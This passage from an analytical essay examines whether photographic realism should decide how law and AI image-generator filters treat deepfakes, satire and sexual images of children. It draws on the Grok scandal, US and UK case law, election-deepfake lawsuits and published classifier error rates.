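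IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit material on Grok despite the restrictions. In July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). The case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

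American law was poorly suited to much of the scandal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so a picture that strips someone down to a bikini will usually fall outside it, however realistic it looks. Minnesota tried to close such gaps by banning "nudification" technology itself, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick considers the technology contemptible but thinks the law is badly drafted, far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

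### Why American child protection law turns partly on realism

Sexual images of children are the only category that companies, courts and the public all treat as potentially harmful even when no real person is depicted. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, found that 94.3% of respondents were concerned that deepfakes would add to child abuse material online, compared with 87.4% who were concerned about election results. Bariach and colleagues describe child abuse material as the only kind of generated likeness that some countries criminalise even for private storage and viewing.

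Because the US Constitution protects speech, lawmakers have had to say exactly what the harm is. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that states could ban sexual material made with real children even if it was not legally obscene. Its main reason was that producing the material involves abuse and circulating the record of that abuse continues the injury to the child.

Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography in 1996 to pictures that merely appeared to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the extension because a wholly computer-made image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government had argued that such images might encourage abusers or help them win a child's trust, but the Court thought the link to actual crimes too indirect. The government also argued that realistic fakes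 would make it hard to prosecute people who had used real children. The Court answered that the state may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but wrote that the government might have a good enough reason for some regulation if technology improved so much that guilty defendants could escape conviction by claiming their pictures were computer-made. That was speculation in 2002, but image generators have since made the defence much more plausible.

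The judgment left in place the part of the 1996 law that covers pictures altered so that an identifiable real child appears in a sexual scene. The Court thought these pictures were closer to the material in *Ferber* because they involve a real child's interests. Several federal appeal courts have since upheld convictions for such pictures.

Congress responded to *Ashcroft* with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which divides images between two kinds of offence according to how realistic they are. It defines computer-generated images as child pornography if an ordinary viewer would conclude that they show an actual minor, and it expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A separate offence covers obscene depictions of minors of any kind, including cartoons, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists. The penalties are broadly the same, but the government must prove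 that a drawing is obscene, which means among other things that it lacks serious artistic or other value. In 2008 a federal appeal court upheld convictions under the obscenity offence for Japanese-style cartoons.

Wholly AI-generated images test both parts of this arrangement. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, under the obscenity offence over realistic images made with Stable Diffusion, which let them avoid the question of whether *Ashcroft* protects realistic images of children who don't exist. In February 2025 a federal judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead but dismissed the possession charge, because a 1969 Supreme Court ruling protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed. The 1969 ruling doesn't protect the possession of records of the abuse of real children.

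Some cases involving Grok may be simpler because the users started from photographs of real children. Masnick reports that police have arrested several people accused of using Grok to make abuse material, sometimes after X itself reported them. If the child is identifiable, prosecutors can rely on the part of the law that *Ashcroft* left in place.

### The British offence for drawings

England and Wales also distinguish between photographs and drawings, but ban both. Since 1994, the law on indecent photographs of children has covered "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, which covers drawings and other non-photographic pictures, including those of imaginary children. An image is prohibited only if it is pornographic, has certain explicit content, and is grossly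 offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.

| Sexual image | United States, federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of a real child | Banned without proof of obscenity | Banned; up to 5 years for possession, 10 for making or sharing |
| Picture altered to show an identifiable real child | Banned without proof of obscenity | Same as a recording if it looks like a photograph |
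| Photorealistic image of an invented child | Within the statutory ban, but constitutionally uncertain unless obscene | Same as a recording |
| Drawing of an invented child | Banned if obscene; private possession may be protected | Banned if it meets the 2009 test; up to 3 years for possession |

British law treats a photographic look as an aggravating factor, while American law uses it to decide what prosecutors have to prove. Britain makes an exception for tracings and other images derived from an indecent photograph of a child, which have counted as photographs since 2008. This makes sense if the concern is the child in the original photograph, because turning it into a drawing does not undo what happened to the child.

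### The case for a flat ban and the case for distinctions

The best reason to treat realistic sexual images of children more severely is that they slow investigators' search for real victims. Investigators can set a cartoon aside at a glance, but they may have to examine a photorealistic image closely to know whether a child is in danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit can examine 200 photographic images a day and that 20% of those it receives show unidentified real children. It then examines 40 images of these children a day. If generators double the number of photographic images without adding any real victims, the share drops to 10% and the unit examines only 20. Adding any number of cartoons instead would barely change the result. The delay comes only from how realistic the generated images look, and it harms children who don't appear in them.

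Realism also lets offenders claim that genuine records of abuse are AI-made, an example of the liar's dividend. A realistic picture of a particular child also makes a blackmailer's threat more credible than a drawing would.

The case for banning sexual images of children in every style starts from the child's age, because a child can't give the consent that would excuse a similar picture of an adult. Even a cartoon can humiliate a pupil at school if the pupil is recognisable. If the child is imaginary, the argument relies on less certain effects, such as making sexual interest in children seem normal or giving abusers something to show a victim. The Supreme Court thought such effects too remote to justify a criminal ban, and researchers haven't established how often they occur.

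The main objection to a ban is that it may prohibit serious work. In *Ashcroft*, the Court worried about films and books that deal with teenage sexuality, and pointed out that Shakespeare's Juliet is thirteen. It can also be hard to tell how old a drawn character is meant to be. These are strong reasons for care when the penalty is prison, but much weaker ones for a company. Legitimate users lose very little when a company refuses to generate sexual images of minors, while an exception for cartoons would invite people to ask for a cartoon of a real child. The major companies accordingly ban sexual content involving minors in any style.

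For adults, the wrong depends mainly on whether a real person is recognisable, even in a drawing. A photographic image of nobody in particular usually doesn't violate anyone. For children, the wrong depends mainly on the age shown, and a likeness to a real child makes it worse. *D* is still probably positive for both. A photographic look makes it more likely that people will believe the picture, that the victim will have to deny it, and that a threat to publish it will work. Realistic images of children also take up the time of people searching for real victims. These are good reasons to punish realistic images more heavily or deal with them sooner, but they don't justify a company generating the drawn version.

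## Realism as a test that a filter has to apply

A safety rule can usefully test for a photographic look even if the look itself causes no harm. Shops that sell alcohol check customers' age because they can't measure maturity. The age limit stops some sensible teenagers and lets some reckless adults through, but it is quick to check and leaves little to argue about. Realism could be a similar proxy. Its usefulness depends on how often it leads to the wrong decision and how serious those mistakes are.

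### Why a company might test style

Software that checks a finished picture can estimate whether it looks like a photograph, but it can't determine from the picture whether the user wants to deceive voters or amuse a friend, or who will later see a copy. The picture of the pope in a puffer jacket, for example, fooled people mainly after it spread beyond the Midjourney forum.

If a style test restricts only photographic images, the company also doesn't have to decide whether a cartoon of a president in a nappy is fair comment or abuse. Companies that try to make that judgment can end up with rules as broad as Midjourney's ban on inflammatory pictures of public figures.

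The test also targets the marginal risk that OpenAI stresses in its system cards, and restricting convincing fakes takes away little that ordinary users used to have. This reasoning was stronger a few years ago, when photorealistic generation was rare.

Intent is partly visible to the company that runs the generator, because it also has the user's request. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a monitoring model trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, and it analyses uploaded pictures together with the instructions for editing them. OpenAI also reports that its evaluations have moved from matching pictures against a list of categories towards estimating the risk of a really harmful output. A request for a picture that will make people think a rival was drunk reveals far more about intent than the finished picture would. But someone with bad intentions can word a request innocently,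 and a social network may have only the picture to judge.

### Satire that looks real

California's ban on deceptive election media shows why a realism test protects satire less well than it seems to. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris with the word "parody" in the title. In it, an AI copy of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video in a post viewed over 100 million times, and Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in an ad like this should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws on deceptive election content, and Kohls sued the same day.

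One of the laws, AB 2839, used a realism test. It applied to digitally created or altered election content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The content also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Satire was lawful if it carried a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. The law didn't cover ordinary newspaper cartoons, because they don't look like authentic records.

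California argued that Kohls's video was safe for the same reason: a parody doesn't claim to be authentic. In October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025, the same court found the whole law unconstitutional in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) and permanently barred California from enforcing it against Kohls and the other plaintiffs.

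The court rejected the argument about parody because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. California had said earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. When the judge later asked whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position, which the court treated as a sign that the law was too vague.

This problem goes beyond one badly drafted law. Parody works by imitation, so a good parody of a campaign advertisement will look and sound like one. A realism test catches photographic satire but not drawn satire, and it's more likely to catch a skilful imitation than a clumsy one.

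The disclaimer didn't solve this either. Text of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video, and the court wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". In 2024 the court had thought a narrower labelling rule might be constitutional, and it let a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings stand. In 2025 it rejected that requirement too, because only certain speakers had to comply.

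But the law failed mainly for reasons other than its realism test. The court accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. It objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, and that almost anyone who received a fake could sue over it. The court also found that harm to a candidate's prospects was impossible to predict. For example, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others.

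The court suggested that California could instead target false claims about when and where to vote, or falsehoods that lead to actual interference with voters. Both suggestions depend on a fake's content or effects rather than its style. The court also preferred fact-checking and counter-speech to restrictions, but it was more optimistic about corrections than the study of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes justifies.

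Hawaii's law came closer to testing plausibility. It covered digital election advertisements that would make a reasonable viewer believe that someone had said or done what the advertisement showed. The state argued that no reasonable viewer would believe satire. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), partly because people had mistaken articles from the satirical site The Babylon Bee for real news. The court struck down the law in January, and Hawaii agreed in May to settle the case, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free-Speech Law in Hawaii*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom.

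One of the pictures at issue in Hawaii is particularly hard for any filter to judge. Dawn O'Brien, who opposes Governor Josh Green, wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Green for re-election. It would look like a photograph of an ordinary political event, with nothing absurd in it. Followers who know O'Brien's views might get the joke, but a stranger who saw a copy would think the endorsement was real. No test of the picture alone can determine whether it is satire or deception, because that depends on what the viewer knows.

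The second California law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. The court barred California from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

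In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Rumble says it knows of no technical tool that can determine whether content is "materially deceptive". Its users upload 12,000 hours of video a day, and its reviewers would have to check reported clips against what at least 866 candidates actually said. Rumble has an interest in making the law sound unworkable, but a realism filter would have helped it little, because most footage of politicians on a video site is genuine and so looks photographic too.

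Realism is more informative inside a generator than on a platform, because everything a generator produces is synthetic. If a generator produces a photorealistic image of a real senator under arrest, the company already knows the image is fake and only has to judge whether anyone will believe it. A platform must first find out whether the image is fake.

The American rulings limit what governments may prohibit or require. OpenAI or Google may refuse to make a photographic parody for any reason, and European governments can restrict more speech than American ones, as Denis Leroy's fine for a cartoon shows. But a company that wants to allow satire has the same practical difficulty as California, and its software has to allow or refuse each request within seconds.

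### Counting a filter's mistakes

A style test is only as reliable as the software that applies it, and recall and precision measure that software's mistakes. Recall is the share of the pictures it should flag that it does flag, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A filter can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, but with very low precision, or perfect precision by flagging only the most obvious case, but with almost no recall.

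OpenAI published the recall and precision of a classifier that it used in March 2025 to stop people from editing uploaded pictures of photorealistic children. It has since released two newer generations of its image generator, so the figures show how such a filter behaves but not how well the current ones work. The test set had close to 4,000 images, of which 1,113 showed a photorealistic child. Recall was 0.97 and precision 0.80, which gives roughly the following counts.

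| Image | Flagged as a photorealistic child | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a photorealistic child | 1,080 | 33 | 1,113 |
| Shows anything else | 270 | 2,630 | 2,900 |

The classifier therefore had a false-positive rate of about 9%, meaning that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the images that did not show a photorealistic child. Its precision was as high as 0.80 only because more than a quarter of the test images did show one. Precision falls when the images a filter looks for are rarer, as it does for people judging videos when fakes are rare.

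Suppose that only 5% of uploads show a photorealistic child. This figure is illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published the real share. Of 10,000 uploads, 500 would show such a child. The classifier would catch 485 of them and wrongly flag about 885 of the other 9,500. Even though the classifier hadn't changed, its precision would fall to about 35%, so nearly two out of three flags would be mistakes.

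OpenAI's other figures imply that at least about two-thirds of the 270 false flags were photorealistic adults labelled as children. The classifier labelled only 77.6% of the 919 photorealistic adults as adults, so it got about 206 wrong. It missed the photorealistic person in only about 20 of the 2,033 images that contained one, so most of the 206 must have been labelled "child". This was partly deliberate, because OpenAI had tuned the classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases.

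The classifier also made mistakes about style. Its precision for photorealistic people of any age was 0.905, so it wrongly labelled about 210 images as containing a photorealistic person, roughly one in nine of the images without one. Style may be easier to see than intent, but computers still got it wrong fairly often in 2025.

Whether a precision of 35% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Here, a false flag stops an adult with a youthful face from editing a holiday photo, which is annoying but not serious, while a missed child could end up in a degrading picture if the other safeguards also failed. It therefore makes sense to accept many false flags. If a flag led OpenAI to close the user's account, a filter whose flags were wrong about two times out of three would be indefensible.

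OpenAI's tests of the whole system also show that the share of acceptable requests refused depends heavily on the mix of prompts. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the safeguards, letting the chat model refuse requests cut the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the share fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The everyday figure is the better measure of how much legitimate speech a filter blocks, though it can hide a much higher error rate for a small group such as political satirists.

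### Where the photograph ends

Realism is also a matter of degree, but a yes-or-no rule has to treat every image as either realistic or not. A heavily retouched fashion photograph, a video game character and a painting copied from a snapshot all fall somewhere between a press photo and a stick figure. In practice, a classifier scores how realistic each image is, and the company chooses the score at which the rule begins to apply, though there is no natural cutoff. A lower threshold catches more dangerous fakes but also more harmless illustrations.

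Other pictures combine styles. An artist can put a photographed face on a drawn body, and a fake news page can mislead readers mainly through the text beside a photograph. Kohls's video combined a campaign advertisement with an invented voice, which a filter that checked only the images would have missed. A rule that covers only fully photographic pictures misses the photographed face on a drawn body, though that picture may humiliate the person as much as a fully photographic one. Extending the rule to any picture with a photographic element would catch a great many collages.

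The main objection to a style rule, in terms of harm, is that it still allows the same content as a drawing, as Stability AI's cartoon default does. Such a rule will usually stop someone trying to convince voters that a senator has been arrested, but not someone trying to humiliate the senator or an ethnic group.

Rules that ignore style can still have some of these problems, because the software that applies them may be sensitive to style. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested eight image safety classifiers on real-world and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories of unsafe content. The researchers judged each picture by its content and intention, regardless of form. Some classifiers trained on real-world images did worse on AI-generated ones. To find out why, the researchers turned unsafe pictures into oil paintings without changing the shapes in them, and concluded that artistic style was one of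 the causes. A company can therefore write a rule that covers drawings and photographs equally and still enforce it mainly against photographs. Newer classifiers may well do better, but a company can only find out by testing them on the same content in several styles.

The people whose judgements companies use to test filters don't separate style from harm either. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI images, about 50 each, together with the prompts behind them. The prompts came from a collection designed to provoke harmful output. The annotators could explain their ratings, and left 5,372 comments.

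The instructions didn't mention image quality, but many annotators treated visual flaws as part of the harm. They called distorted faces disturbing, and one took a distortion as a sign that the person was in pain. Another called a different picture "not harmful at all" and said the man just had "a bit of a distorted face". One annotator found a picture less scary than its prompt because it looked like a video game figurine.

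These comments suggest that perceived harm doesn't simply rise with realism. An obviously artificial figure can make a violent scene easier to look at, while a face that is nearly photographic but slightly wrong can be worse than either a good photograph or a cartoon. A filter trained on such ratings may learn to flag ugly pictures as well as harmful ones, though this confusion should fade as generators improve and produce fewer distorted faces. But the figurine comment is only one remark, a third of the annotators left no comments, and the annotators never saw the same scene in two styles. The study is good evidence that appearance affects safety judgements, but we can't tell from it by how much.

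One picture showed a sleeping man covered in red, made from a prompt that asked for red paint. The annotators cited violence 28 times as the reason it was harmful, and some pointed out that people who hadn't read the prompt would assume the paint was blood. As with O'Brien's picture, a fair decision needs information that isn't in the image, but here the prompt makes the image look more innocent, not less.

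Wang and colleagues also noticed that some harms outweighed others. Nudity in particular seemed to outweigh stereotypes, perhaps because people usually find it easier to agree on whether a body is naked than on when a picture becomes a stereotype. A filter based on such judgements would probably detect nudity better than ethnic caricature, even if the written rule treated them as equally serious.

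### Three rules and five pictures

In practice, a company that runs an image generator has to choose between rules, and a rule that ignores realism can also go wrong. The company could, for example, use one of three simple designs.

- **Style first:** block photographic images that put a real person in an invented scene, and let drawings through.
- **Content first:** block pictures of real people being arrested or in sexual scenes, and demeaning pictures of ethnic groups, in any style.
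- **Separate tests:** block a picture if it could pass for a genuine record of a believable event, if it shows a recognisable person in a sexual scene without consent, or if it relies on a demeaning stereotype of a group.

The separate tests cover deception, violation of the person shown and degradation of a group. We can apply all three designs to five pictures, assuming for now that the software makes no mistakes. The first is a fake photograph of a senator's arrest. The second is a newspaper-style cartoon of the same arrest. The third is a drawn advertisement that sells a product with an ethnic caricature. The fourth is a photographic parody in which penguins in police caps arrest the senator. The fifth is a sexual drawing of a named adult who hasn't agreed to it.

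| Picture | Style first | Content first | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake photograph of the arrest | Blocks it | Blocks it | Block it as deception |
| Cartoon of the arrest | Allows it | Blocks legitimate satire | Allow it |
| Ethnic caricature in an advertisement | Misses the degradation of a group | Blocks it | Block it as degradation |
| Photographic parody with penguins | Blocks legitimate satire | Blocks legitimate satire | Allow it |
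| Sexual drawing of a named adult | Misses the violation | Blocks it | Block it as violation |

The style-first rule fails on both harmful drawings. It also blocks the image of penguins arresting a senator, which nobody would believe. A company could fix that by adding a plausibility test, as YouTube does when it exempts the unicorn rider from disclosure. But changing how the rule treats photographs would not help with the advertisement or the sexual drawing.

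The content-first rule catches every harmful picture in the table, but it can't separate the fake photograph from the cartoon, because they show the same event. A rule that ignores style has to allow both or block both. If it allows pictures of public figures being arrested so that cartoonists can work, it also allows the fake photograph on the eve of an election. The company could exempt satire, but then a reviewer would need some way to decide that the photograph isn't satire, and the most obvious clue is that it looks real. This is the best reason to keep realism somewhere in the rules.

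The separate tests handle all five pictures correctly, but this is weak evidence that they work, because each picture is a clear example of one problem and the tests were written with those problems in mind. O'Brien's picture of Trump endorsing Green is a harder case. It would fail the deception test because it could pass for a photograph of a believable event. A company that blocked it for that reason would be blocking political satire, as critics of the laws in California and Hawaii feared. If the company let the picture through, some voters would believe it.

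A company has options that the courts denied to California. It could put a small permanent mark on photographic pictures of politicians, which would stay on most copies and leave most of the joke intact. The mark would not prevent all the damage, since many people still relied on fake confessions after reading a warning, but that risk may be acceptable for a picture of an ordinary endorsement.

Several tests also mean several chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each of the three wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable pictures, and that the mistakes are independent. Together they wrongly block

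$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

of acceptable pictures, nearly three times as many as a single test with the same error rate. The tests are also unlikely to be equally accurate. Software can look for nudity and a known face, but a new ethnic caricature requires knowledge of what people have said about the group. A test that is right in principle may therefore be wrong more often than a crude style filter. A small company that can afford only one good classifier might reasonably begin with fake photographs, as long as it doesn't tell itself that the drawings are harmless.

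None of the designs covers two of the five routes to harm: the mobilisation of people who are already hostile and the loss of trust in recordings. This is because a filter that checks one picture at a time can do little about either.

The main advantage of separate tests is that a company can set a different threshold for each. It can accept many false alarms for sexual pictures of real people, because a user who can't generate one loses very little. It should accept fewer for political pictures, because a wrongly blocked picture may be criticism that people need to be free to make. With a single style threshold, the company has to make the same compromise for both. If it sets the threshold low enough to stop nearly every photographic sexual fake, it will also block a lot of photographic satire, and sexual drawings of real people will still get through.

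Realism therefore fits naturally within the deception test. If an image of the senator's arrest is a cartoon, the company can skip the difficult question of whether anyone would believe it, which saves time and leaves cartoonists alone. The cartoon still has to pass the other two tests, because a drawing can also degrade a group or sexualise a real person. Even within the deception test, this shortcut would let through fake courtroom sketches and official documents unless the company treated formats that people use as records as if they were photographic.
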